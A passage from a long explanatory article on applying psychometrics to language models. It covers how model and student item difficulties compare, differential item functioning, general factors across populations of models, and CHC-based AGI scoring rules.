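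The agreement was still weak. It was highest on the easiest level of the Cambridge questions, where correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. On some history questions for fourth-graders, the correlations were negative, so models were more confident of the right answer when the question was harder for children. The children's own success rates correlated at close to 1 with the predictions of the human IRT curves. The models also resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

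Some of this may come from the format, because the models had to rely on written descriptions of images, and history and economics questions contain more images than reading questions do. A model's confidence is also only a proxy for how often it answers correctly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used actual right and wrong answers instead. They treated 21 models as a class of students, gave them more than 4,000 questions from medical, English and college admission exams, and fitted a Rasch model to the results to estimate each question's difficulty. These estimates matched human difficulties even less well than the models' own guesses about what students find hard, which had an average correlation of only 0.28. Many questions that were hard for people were trivial for the models.

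This ceiling lowers the correlation with human difficulty even if the underlying order is the same for people and models. If all 21 models solve two questions, the researcher can't tell which is harder for them.

A larger and weaker pool of models reduces the problem. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of items in six AI benchmarks, using results from more than 4,000 models on each. Newer models that were not used in the estimates also did steadily worse on the items with higher difficulty, so the estimates were not just noise. Yet they had little or no correlation with most human-based measures of difficulty, such as school grade and expert ratings. The strongest correlations were with answer length in one set of maths problems (0.56) and with the number of reasoning steps in another (0.49), but in the first set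 the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08.

None of those measures records how often people fail an item, and they don't agree consistently with each other. The weak correlations may therefore be due as much to the human measures as to the models. But other studies found similar correlations. In *RIDE* (2025), difficulty for 35 models correlated at 0.34 with human ratings of the same maths problems. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Park and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.35 between difficulties estimated from 65 models and difficulties estimated from people's answers. At 0.35, the two sets of difficulties share about 12% of their variation.

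*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a strong exception, an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's answers to algebra questions recovered the human order of difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.87. However, the typical error in estimated difficulty (b) was 1.90 on a test whose items ranged only from −2 to 2, which is enough to move an item of average difficulty almost to either end of the test. Agreement between people and models therefore depends heavily on the subject and the model, and a tester can't assume it for a new test.

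### Judging what other people find hard

A model might predict well which questions people find hard even if its own mistakes follow a different pattern, just as a mathematician who finds long division easy may still know that children struggle with it. Test publishers would like such predictions to be accurate because that would spare them expensive trials with students.

In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam, on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared the ratings with official difficulties based on students' answers. The highest rank correlation was 0.37, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model underestimated the difficulty, and OpenAI's o3 did so by about three points on average. Giving every question the average rating would have produced smaller errors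 than any of the ten models did, but it would not have distinguished easy questions from hard ones.

Newer models are not necessarily better at judging how hard a question is for people. Wang and colleagues asked several GPT models to label questions from a reading and writing test for US college admission as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 43% of the hard questions and GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 5%. GPT-5 labelled none of them correctly and called more than half of them easy. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer made its labels worse. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the true levels was 0.41 at the lowest reasoning setting and 0.20 at the default. Wang and colleagues suggest that capable models are subject to a "curse of knowledge", the difficulty an expert has in imagining not knowing something.

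Models are better at reproducing which questions students find hard when a prompt gives them a particular student to imitate. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) prompted models to act as maths students with different skill levels, then fitted an item response theory (IRT) model to the simulated answers. When real students found one question easy and another hard, the method ranked the two correctly 77–90% of the time.

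Zhou and colleagues gave models more detailed instructions, specifying which of five skills, such as simplifying fractions, each imaginary student had mastered. They used 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered. Without the skill information, the problem difficulties from Gemini 3.0 Flash in its thinking mode had a rank correlation of 0.24 with those for the real students. The correlation rose to 0.86 with the skill information, and to 0.90 when the mix of skills matched that of the real students.

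This is good evidence that the model can work out which mistakes follow from missing a skill, but not that it normally finds the same problems hard as students do. The claim that a test measures the same trait in models and people is about the model's ordinary answers, for which the correlation was 0.24.

Simulated answers can also be too regular for an IRT model. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, had a model answer 14 questions about digital skills as 1,300 imaginary Koreans, and compared the results with a Rasch scale based on 6,245 real adults. On 12 of the 14 questions, the simulated answers were more regular than the Rasch model predicts. Among real people over 60 with at most a primary education, 86% gave the lowest answer to every question about computers, but none of their simulated counterparts did. The simulated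 answers had an excellent internal consistency of about 0.94, yet they didn't fit the question difficulties estimated from real people.

### Chatbots and students on the same test

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. The researchers believe it is the first study to use this method on chatbots. They used a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high school students and a 40-item maths section from a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 test takers. Six chatbots, an older and a newer version each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, took each test 20 times. The newer versions were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5.

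To look for differential item functioning (DIF) in an item, the researchers compared students and chatbots with the same score on the rest of the test. They used logistic regression to test whether being a chatbot changed the chance of answering the item correctly, and whether the effect depended on ability. This method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 maths items.

The chemistry results are a real version of the two-item example. The students' success rates add up to an average of 15.7 correct answers and the chatbots' to 16.8, so the totals were similar. But across the 22 items, the two sets of success rates have a correlation of about −0.07. A test this short leaves a wide margin of error, but there is no sign that the items that were hard for students were also hard for the chatbots. These are the flagged items that two chemistry experts analysed:

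| Item | What it involves | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Knowing that table salt consists of ions | 56% | 87% |
| 16 | Tracking concentration as a solution changes | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | Applying conservation of mass to a whole system | 48% | 98% |
| 19 | Assigning oxidation states | 37% | 80% |
| 6, 7 | Interpreting partial diagrams and labels of solutions | 92%, 97% | 48%, 67% |
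| 14 | Calculating a mass from a volume of gas | 83% | 46% |
| 15 | Using a hint that gas volumes share the same conditions | 78% | 37% |

The experts concluded that the chatbots did well on items with formal rules and avoided traps based on common misconceptions, such as many students' belief that table salt consists of atoms. Students did better on items that required them to interpret pictures, notice what a phrase implied or carry out a long calculation.

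The evidence for DIF is stronger than the evidence for these explanations. The experts knew which group each item favoured before they described it, and they didn't examine unflagged items for comparison. They attributed the chatbots' failures on item 14 partly to its many steps, but item 16 also has several steps and strongly favoured the chatbots. The 120 answer sheets for each test came from only six chatbots, and the results combine older models with newer ones that did much better overall. Some of the weaknesses may therefore occur mainly in the older models, and some of the newer models' strengths may come from having seen the questions in training.

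To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. The regression flagged nothing on the maths test in any run, and on the chemistry test it was unstable mainly for items weakly related to the rest of the test. A simpler technique, the Mantel–Haenszel method, produced more false alarms and gave the opposite direction for all 20 items that the regression flagged. The labels were probably reversed in one of the two analyses, since the raw success rates on the chemistry items above agree with the regression.

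Researchers can also check whether a single test taker's pattern of right and wrong answers makes sense given the items' difficulty, which is called person fit. If a test taker gets three of five items right, the most orderly pattern is to solve the three easiest and fail the two hardest. The statistic G counts the pairs of items in which the test taker fails the easier one and solves the harder one, so here it is 0. If the test taker failed the two easiest items and solved the three hardest, G would be 2 × 3 = 6, the maximum for that score. Real people fall in between, because even strong students make careless mistakes.

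*Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) calculated G and three related statistics for the chemistry test and 20 items of the entrance exam. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each took the tests 20 times. On both tests, and by all four statistics, every chatbot's answers fitted the expected pattern significantly less well than the students' answers did. The chatbots also differed from each other, so a single correction may not work for all of them.

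Strugatski and Alexandron found that their method for detecting cheating works only while cheats are rare. When chatbots supplied 5% of the answer sheets, those sheets stood out clearly. At 25%, most of the differences were no longer significant, because the chatbots' answers had begun to change which items counted as easy. For the same reason, difficulties estimated from people and models together may describe neither group. Poor fit also isn't enough to identify its cause. Strugatski and Alexandron note that learning disabilities can produce it too.

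Models and people also differ in which wrong answers they choose, which right-or-wrong scoring doesn't record. On questions about physics concepts, Tufino (2026) found that models that make a mistake tend to choose the same wrong option, while students' mistakes are more spread out. Säuberli and colleagues found that models were bad at predicting which wrong options attract people. An earlier study of ENEM, *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (2024), found that the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Portuguese-language model MariTalk did not match those of any socioeconomic group of Brazilian students.

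### The same items in other languages

Item difficulties can also change when all the test takers are AI systems. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 models MGSM, a benchmark of 250 maths word problems in 11 languages. The comparison is between language versions, and the same models took every version, so any differential item functioning (DIF) has to come from how the models handle an item in a particular language.

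After adjusting for some languages being harder for models overall, Dhar and colleagues found significant DIF relative to English in an average of 48.3% of MGSM items. The share ranged from 34% to 63% across languages and was highest in Swahili and Telugu. The average shift was 1.14 logits. On a translated version of MMLU, the benchmark of exam questions, 31.8% of items had significant DIF, and the average shift was 1.50 logits. Across both benchmarks, for items with DIF, a chance of success that would otherwise be 50% changed by about 38 percentage points on average.

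So measurement invariance can fail among AI systems as well as between them and people. All the models tested had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may be more consistent across languages. But a test that ranks models fairly in English could still give misleading results in translation.

In the same study, the difficulty of MGSM items in one language had an average rank correlation of about 0.50 with their difficulty in another. Between French and Telugu, the correlation was only 0.19, even though the same models were solving the same maths problems. If changing the language can reorder difficulties this much, a low correlation with human difficulty doesn't prove that models lack the ability that a test measures in people, though it does show that a tester can't infer that ability from the total score.

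### When anchor items can repair a test

Correcting for DIF relies on partial invariance, which means that some items, called anchors, work the same way in both groups. The anchors put everyone on one ability scale, and the other items can have a separate difficulty for each group. In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), for example, two groups of students took different exams, and the researchers used questions from a pre-test as anchors to compare them.

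Suppose a test has 20 items with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0 for people, and 16 of them have the same parameters for models. A model solves 73% of those 16 items, the anchors, and 27% of the other four. Its ability based on the anchors is θ = 1, so the other four items must have b = 2 for models. The model's IQ is 115 with this correction and about 109 without it, because its total of 12.8 would give θ = 0.57. The researcher could also drop the four items and get 115, but the test would be shorter.

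In practice, nobody labels the anchors in advance, so Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks changed least across languages. This is reasonable, but an item can keep its rank when its difficulty and its neighbours' difficulty change together. They couldn't identify anchors for discrimination because it varied too much between languages.

Zeinfeld and colleagues matched students and chatbots by their scores on the rest of the test, which in effect used all the other items as anchors. If many of those items have DIF, students and chatbots with the same score may differ in ability, and the analysis can flag sound items or miss bad ones. On the chemistry test, the regression flagged almost half the items. It didn't flag item 20, which 55% of students answered correctly and which was correct on all the chatbots' answer sheets, so an unflagged item isn't necessarily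 a safe anchor.

In the two-item test, neither item is a safe anchor, so the scores alone can't determine the model's ability. The model solves the first item 88% of the time and the second 12% of the time, and both items have b = 0 for people. If the first item is the anchor, the model's ability is θ = 2, and the second item has b = 4 for models. If the second item is the anchor, the model's ability is θ = −2, and the first item has b = −4. If the researcher assumes that the two shifts in difficulty cancel out, θ is 0. All three solutions fit the answers perfectly, but they give the model IQs of 130, 70 and 100. Running the model another thousand times wouldn't help the researcher choose between them. The researcher would need evidence from outside the scores, such as proof that the first item was in the training data or that the model had misread the picture in the second.

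## The general factor in people and in populations of models

Treating a model's score on a matrix reasoning test as an IQ assumes that its other abilities are at a similar level, as they tend to be in people. Researchers who compared many models on many benchmarks found that models' scores also correlate, usually more strongly than people's, so a total score is a reasonable summary of how models compare. But the correlations may not come from a single ability, and if they do, it may not be an ability that people share.

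### How to extract a general factor

Factor analysis starts with a correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between every pair of tests. Suppose that among a group of people, vocabulary scores correlate at 0.72 with arithmetic and 0.54 with matrix reasoning, while arithmetic and matrix reasoning correlate at 0.48. A one-factor model treats each score as a mixture of a shared factor and something specific to the test. When scores are standardised, a test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. The loading of vocabulary is therefore √(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48), or 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.6 for matrix reasoning.

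Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 36%, an average of 60%. According to Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), a general factor in people typically accounts for 40–50% of the variation, and tests correlate with each other at 0.45 to 0.50 on average.

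Three loadings can reproduce these three correlations exactly. Twelve tests have 66 correlations but only 12 loadings on a single factor, so one factor may fit them badly and researchers may need more factors. Under a common rule called parallel analysis, researchers keep a factor only if it explains more variance than expected in random data of the same size.

Percentages from different studies are hard to compare. Many researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that varies most. The first component accounts for 72% of the variation in the three tests above, rather than 60%, because this total includes some of what is specific to each test. Batteries with fewer tests also produce higher percentages. If every pair of K tests correlates at r, the first component's share is (1 + (K − 1)r) / K. With r = 0.5, that is 54% for twelve tests and 62.5%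 for four.

### Why people's scores correlate

The calculation is the same whatever caused the correlations, so it yields only what McGrew calls psychometric g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes several ideas of what single capacity might lie behind it. Charles Spearman, who proposed g in 1904, thought of it as mental energy, and Arthur Jensen later suggested processing speed or neural efficiency. Two findings support the idea of a single capacity. General factors from different test batteries correlate with each other at more than 0.95, and g predicts education, job performance and health.

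Several theories attribute these findings to something other than a single capacity. Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory (1916) holds that each test draws on a sample of many small mental elements, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. If there are 1,000 independent elements of equal weight and each test draws on a random 500, two tests share about 250 elements and correlate at about 250 / 500 = 0.5. This is close to the average correlation in people, even though none of the elements is a general ability.

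Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed mutualism, the theory that separate abilities help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more from maths lessons, so reading and maths scores come to correlate even if the two abilities began independently. In process overlap theory (Kovacs and Conway, 2016), any test requires several mental processes, and some of these, such as controlling attention, contribute to many different tests. People who are good at these shared processes do better on all of those tests.

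Each of these theories predicts a general factor, so finding one in people or in models doesn't show which theory is right.

### What studies of models have found

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models listed on the website Hugging Face in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, maths and reasoning, mostly from existing AI benchmarks. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

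Other researchers have found similar patterns with different models and benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks, including logic puzzles and sarcasm detection. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard from July 2026 and analysed the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. A model counts more than once if the leaderboard lists it with different reasoning settings. The exception is Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, who tested 29 early models on 27 tasks and preferred three factors to one.

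| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Share of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 72% of common variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | not given | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 | 90% |
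| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 79% |

Common variance, in the row for Kearns, leaves out whatever is specific to a single test, which makes the share larger.

Part of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. Random error lowers correlations, and human tests contain more of it because people get tired and can't answer thousands of questions. Ilić and Gignac's tests had a median reliability of 0.97, while they put the reliability of Wechsler subtests in practice at about 0.75 to 0.80. Two human tests with a reliability of 0.8 that correlate at 0.48 would correlate at 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 without error. The 12 AI tests were also similar to each other, since all used text and none measured spatial ability, memory span or speed. But the Wechsler verbal subtests are similar to each other too and correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so models probably do have the stronger general factor.

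Researchers agree much less about which factors lie beneath the general factor. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which were comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The three-factor solution fit the data poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, which isn't surprising with 29 models. Zhu reports that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, found eight factors. Ilić and Gignac expected four, matching four broad abilities in the CHC taxonomy, but the four-factor solution produced negative variances, which are impossible. They settled on a general factor plus one that combined knowledge and reading.

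The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to studies that don't meet the preconditions for factor analysis, such as having tests diverse enough to cover the relevant abilities. The choice of models also matters. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed a single programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, and found that only the first two components reappeared across different subsets of models.

The smaller factors may still contain useful information. Zhu used models' other scores to predict their scores on benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use. Three factors explained 81% of the variation and a plain average explained 77%, but the average did better with another family of prediction methods.

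### Training scale as a common cause

A general factor can arise without any general ability. Suppose a model's score on every test is its training scale plus random noise, and the noise is independent from test to test. If training scale has variance V across models and the noise has variance 1, each test has variance V + 1. Any two tests share only the V, so their correlation is

r = V / (V + 1).

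The tests correlate at 0.9 when V = 9 and at 0.5 when V = 1. Factor analysis would find one strong factor in both cases, and that factor would be training scale.

Real models resemble this example to some extent. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model). Kearns found that controlling for parameter count lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns argues that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale.

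The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. An average correlation of 0.48 is about what psychologists find in people, so a substantial general factor remains. But parameter count is only a rough measure of training scale because it leaves out the amount of training data, so a better measure might remove more of the correlation.

Kearns also reports that the dominant factor splits into smaller factors in a statistical model that includes parameter count. But that model uses transformed scores, and when Kearns kept the transformation and left out parameter count, the factors were almost the same size as before (41%, 37% and 14% of common variance). The split therefore seems to come from the transformation.

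Developers no longer publish parameter counts for most leading models, so newer studies control for release date instead. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Removing the trend reduced the factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error included no reduction. After the same kind of correction, the share of variance explained by Krakauer's first component fell from 90% to 77%. Newer models have better data, better training methods and more computing power, so this correction removes real progress along with everything else that changed over time.

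Training at a larger scale might raise every test score by improving either one reasoning ability or many unrelated skills, so even a perfect correlation between the general factor and scale wouldn't rule out a general ability.

### A factor that shrinks when the sample changes

V measures how much the models in a sample differ in training scale, so it isn't a property of any single model. A researcher who compares tiny models with huge ones will find a stronger general factor than one who compares only the best models of a single year.

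In *Benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It warns that benchmarks tend to correlate more highly if their results cover a wide range of release dates. One benchmark has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way.

The effect complicates Krakauer's main finding, that the general factor rose and then fell. On four benchmarks of knowledge, maths and programming, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. The figure was 80% for seven models from the next six months and 64% for four later models. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers specialising their models, for example with long chains of reasoning and tool use.

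The average correlation fell from 0.90 in the first period to 0.73 in the second. In the training-scale example, this means V fell from 9 to 2.7, so the standard deviation of training scale fell from 3 to about 1.6. A sample of models closer together in scale would be enough to produce the decline. Specialisation could also produce it, by raising the variance specific to each test from 1 to about 3.3 while V stayed at 9. The correlations are consistent with either explanation. Krakauer argues that there is almost no time trend within such short periods, but models released in the same month can still differ enormously in size.

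The 64% figure is even weaker evidence. Krakauer acknowledges in an appendix that four models are too few for a significance test. Random scores for four models on four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component that explains around 60% of the variance on average, because with so few models some benchmarks will correlate by chance.

Krakauer also removed the first component from scores on five benchmarks and examined the correlations that remained. Most were negative, averaging −0.24, and he concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the calculation itself produces negative correlations. When all the tests have nearly equal weights in the component, as they did here, what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that scores above expectation on one test must therefore score below it on others. With five tests, this alone gives an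 average correlation of about −1 / (5 − 1), or −0.25.

### Differences between models and the workings of one model

A general factor describes how models differ from each other, and we may learn little from it about how any one of them works. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes, engines and stereos than cheap ones, so a factor analysis of cars would produce a general factor of quality. A mechanic who took one car apart wouldn't find a part that corresponds to that factor. The brakes and the stereo are separate systems that are good in the same cars because the manufacturer spent more on both.

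In the training-scale example, too, the general factor is strong across models but absent within each one. If a researcher runs one model a thousand times, its training scale never changes, so V = 0 and the correlation between tests is 0 / (0 + 1) = 0.

AI developers may be producing a general factor as car makers do, by improving many separate things at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

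Epoch AI found weak evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its data, which was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on this component were good at long computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced maths, and the top five were all versions of Claude from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and those models' maths hadn't improved as much.

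Burnell and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). This hints that the two factors don't reflect a single ability, because a change in training should then move both in the same direction. However, the study compared different models, which also differed in other ways. A developer could test the idea properly by training copies of one model on different skills and measuring which other skills improve.

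### Whether people and models have the same factor

Even if a general ability causes the correlations among models, and a general ability causes those among people, the two abilities could be different. Each analysis defines its factor by the differences within one population, so the analyses can't establish that the two factors reflect the same ability.

If people and models shared the same general factor, a person and a model at the same level should do about equally well on each test. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, analysed people and models together and found that most people score near the top on abstract visual puzzles and near chance on expert science questions, while many models do the reverse. On one set of science questions, educated non-specialists got 22% right, slightly below chance, and the best model got about 95%. A single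 scale can't put people above models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions, so the post uses four scales. The data are sparse, with scores for only 6% of the combinations of test taker and benchmark.

Matrix puzzles may also relate differently to other abilities in models. In people, fluid reasoning tests such as matrix puzzles are among the best indicators of g. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*, models' scores on matrix puzzles shown as images correlated at only 0.09 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. That figure is based on at most ten models, so it is very uncertain. If it held up in a larger sample, matrix puzzles would be nearly useless for estimating a model's general ability.

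Equal factor loadings in people and models would be better evidence, and measurement invariance requires them. But even equal loadings wouldn't show that the general factor has the same cause in both. If brain efficiency varied among people as much as training scale varies among models, and each affected every test equally, the two correlation matrices would be identical.

Ilić and Gignac cite studies that found general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer, and Krakauer cites one in mice. A dog that does better than 99% of dogs does not have the intelligence of a person with an IQ of 135, even though that person does better than about 99% of people. A general factor means that scores on different tests rise and fall together, whatever their level, so a population of very weak models could have a strong general factor. This is why Gignac and Szodorai (2024), whose proposal Ilić and Gignac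 adopt, define artificial general intelligence by positive correlations between test scores instead of by human-level performance.

The case for a shared cause is stronger for dogs than for models, because dogs and people inherited similar brains from a common ancestor. Researchers still dispute whether g in other species is a cause of test performance or only a summary of it. Models learned from text that people wrote, which could give their abilities a partly human structure, but the failure of Ilić and Gignac's four-factor model does not support that idea.

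### Achievement or intelligence

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" because they were unsure that it was intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai had argued that language models may instead show artificial achievement, meaning expertise in the kinds of task they trained on. They hold that intelligence requires solving problems that are new to the test taker. Krakauer says Ilić and Gignac concluded that the factor was achievement, but they leave the question open.

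A general factor can't show whether tests measure intelligence or achievement, because differences in achievement also produce one. Pupils who study hard tend to get better marks in history, chemistry and French, even if studying one subject does nothing for the others. Similarly, a model trained on more material in every subject will do better on tests across those subjects.

Ilić and Gignac's tests were also poorly suited to the question. None was a matrix test, and two of the three that they classified as fluid reasoning were maths tests. The third, HellaSwag, involves choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In these models, it correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the two maths tests but at 0.83 to 0.86 with three sets of knowledge questions, so it was more like a test of knowledge than of reasoning.

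Psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a more direct test in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of IQ tests for a computer. At the first level, its developers could supply data and algorithms for those tests, as IBM had done for the quiz. At the second, the computer would have to rely on its existing programming. Detterman would count only success at the second level as intelligence.

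Ilić and Gignac suggest that current models may partly meet the second condition, since developers know they shouldn't train on the benchmarks. But a test can be new to the developers and still resemble thousands of problems in the training data. Abstract puzzles reduce this problem if developers haven't trained their models on similar ones. In the LessWrong post's main analysis, the best models had probably overtaken the average person on such puzzles by the end of August 2026, but human experts were still ahead. Four of the analysis's ten runs reached a different solution, in which the average person was still ahead too.

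## Human ability taxonomies used to rate AI systems

A model's matrix score is a poor guide to its other abilities, so some researchers want to test each major ability separately. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) taxonomy and use it to rate progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of mental tasks that people can.

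### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include McGrew, who combined Carroll's model of abilities with the Cattell-Horn model to form CHC. The paper derives ten domains from CHC's broad abilities and makes each worth 10 points. A system's total is its AGI Score, and 100% means AGI.

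| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

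Each domain's points are split among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning has 4 points for induction, which includes matrix puzzles, and 2 for deduction. Another 2 are for theory of mind, such as working out whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy. Planning a trip under constraints is worth 1 point, as is inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback, a task neuropsychologists use with patients. GPT-5 lost 2 points on induction and 1 on the sorting rule.

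Many of the AGI Score's tasks come from human test batteries, but unlike the HeiQ, it has no fixed set of items. Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task, give examples, and leave graders to judge by hand whether a system can do it, using the best datasets available at the time. They argue that this approach will stay useful longer than a fixed dataset, which developers can train on and which rarely covers the whole ability. They acknowledge that different graders may give the same system different scores. Nobody can estimate the margin of error for the 57% score until several graders have rated the same systems independently.

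Hendrycks and colleagues describe 100% as the score of a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, including calculus and competition-style geometry, not the score of the average graduate. They report no scores from a sample of people, so it is unclear how the average graduate would score. If typical graduates would score 80%, GPT-5 was closer to their level than "57% of the way to AGI" suggests.

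GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its AGI Score is a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026, but newer scores are hard to find. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the original figures.

### How the total depends on the rule

Because the points are added, a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. GPT-5 can't store new long-term memories at all, but this lowers its total by only 10 points. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0% this way.

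Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and that the average hides gaps. The proposal uses a family of means,

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

in which s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes weaknesses even more. For a system with just two domains, scored 90 and 10, the three means are 50, 30 and 18. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

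The worst problem with this rule is that small changes to a score near zero can change the result a lot. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage instead of 0%, its geometric mean would have been 39%. With a score of 30%, the geometric mean would have been 54%, while the ordinary average would have risen only from 57% to 60%. Fourati replaces exact zeros with a tiny constant (10⁻⁶), which is why the paper reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. A constant of 1% would have given 39%, so the choice of constant affects the result more than most real improvements would.

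Fourati also points out that the stricter scores resemble results on difficult benchmarks. GPT-5 Pro got about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, which is much closer to the stricter score of 24% than to the ordinary average of 57%. But percentages on different tests have no common unit, so a match between them is weak evidence. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 got 59.7% on MindCube, a test of spatial memory, which by the same reasoning would support the ordinary average.

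The main argument for a strict rule is that people with an extreme weakness in one ability, such as those with severe amnesia, often can't function well. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term storage would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. But a deaf adult who got no points for auditory processing would have a geometric mean of zero, and nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Whether a zero is disqualifying depends on which ability is missing and what the person or system has to do.

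Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting all abilities equally. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing can't build on experience. He regards intelligence as what philosophers call a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties that occur together because something keeps them together. Biological species are the standard example, because shared ancestry and reproduction keep their members alike. On this view, an evaluation should give more weight to abilities that support many others and check that a system's abilities last.

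As a starting point, Reynolds proposes weighting each ability mainly by how strongly it loads on the general factor in people, adjusted for which abilities seem to depend on others. His illustrative weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed. Memory storage gets 7%, down from 10%, so its absence is penalised less, even though the proposal began with a complaint about memory. With these weights, GPT-5's total rises to 64%.

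The cause is the use of human loadings, which reflect differences between people. Almost everyone can store new memories to some extent, so factor analysis of human data can't show what happens to a mind that stores none. Reynolds recognises that the loadings are only correlations and wants to replace them eventually with results from experiments on AI systems. Researchers would weaken one ability and measure the effect on the rest.

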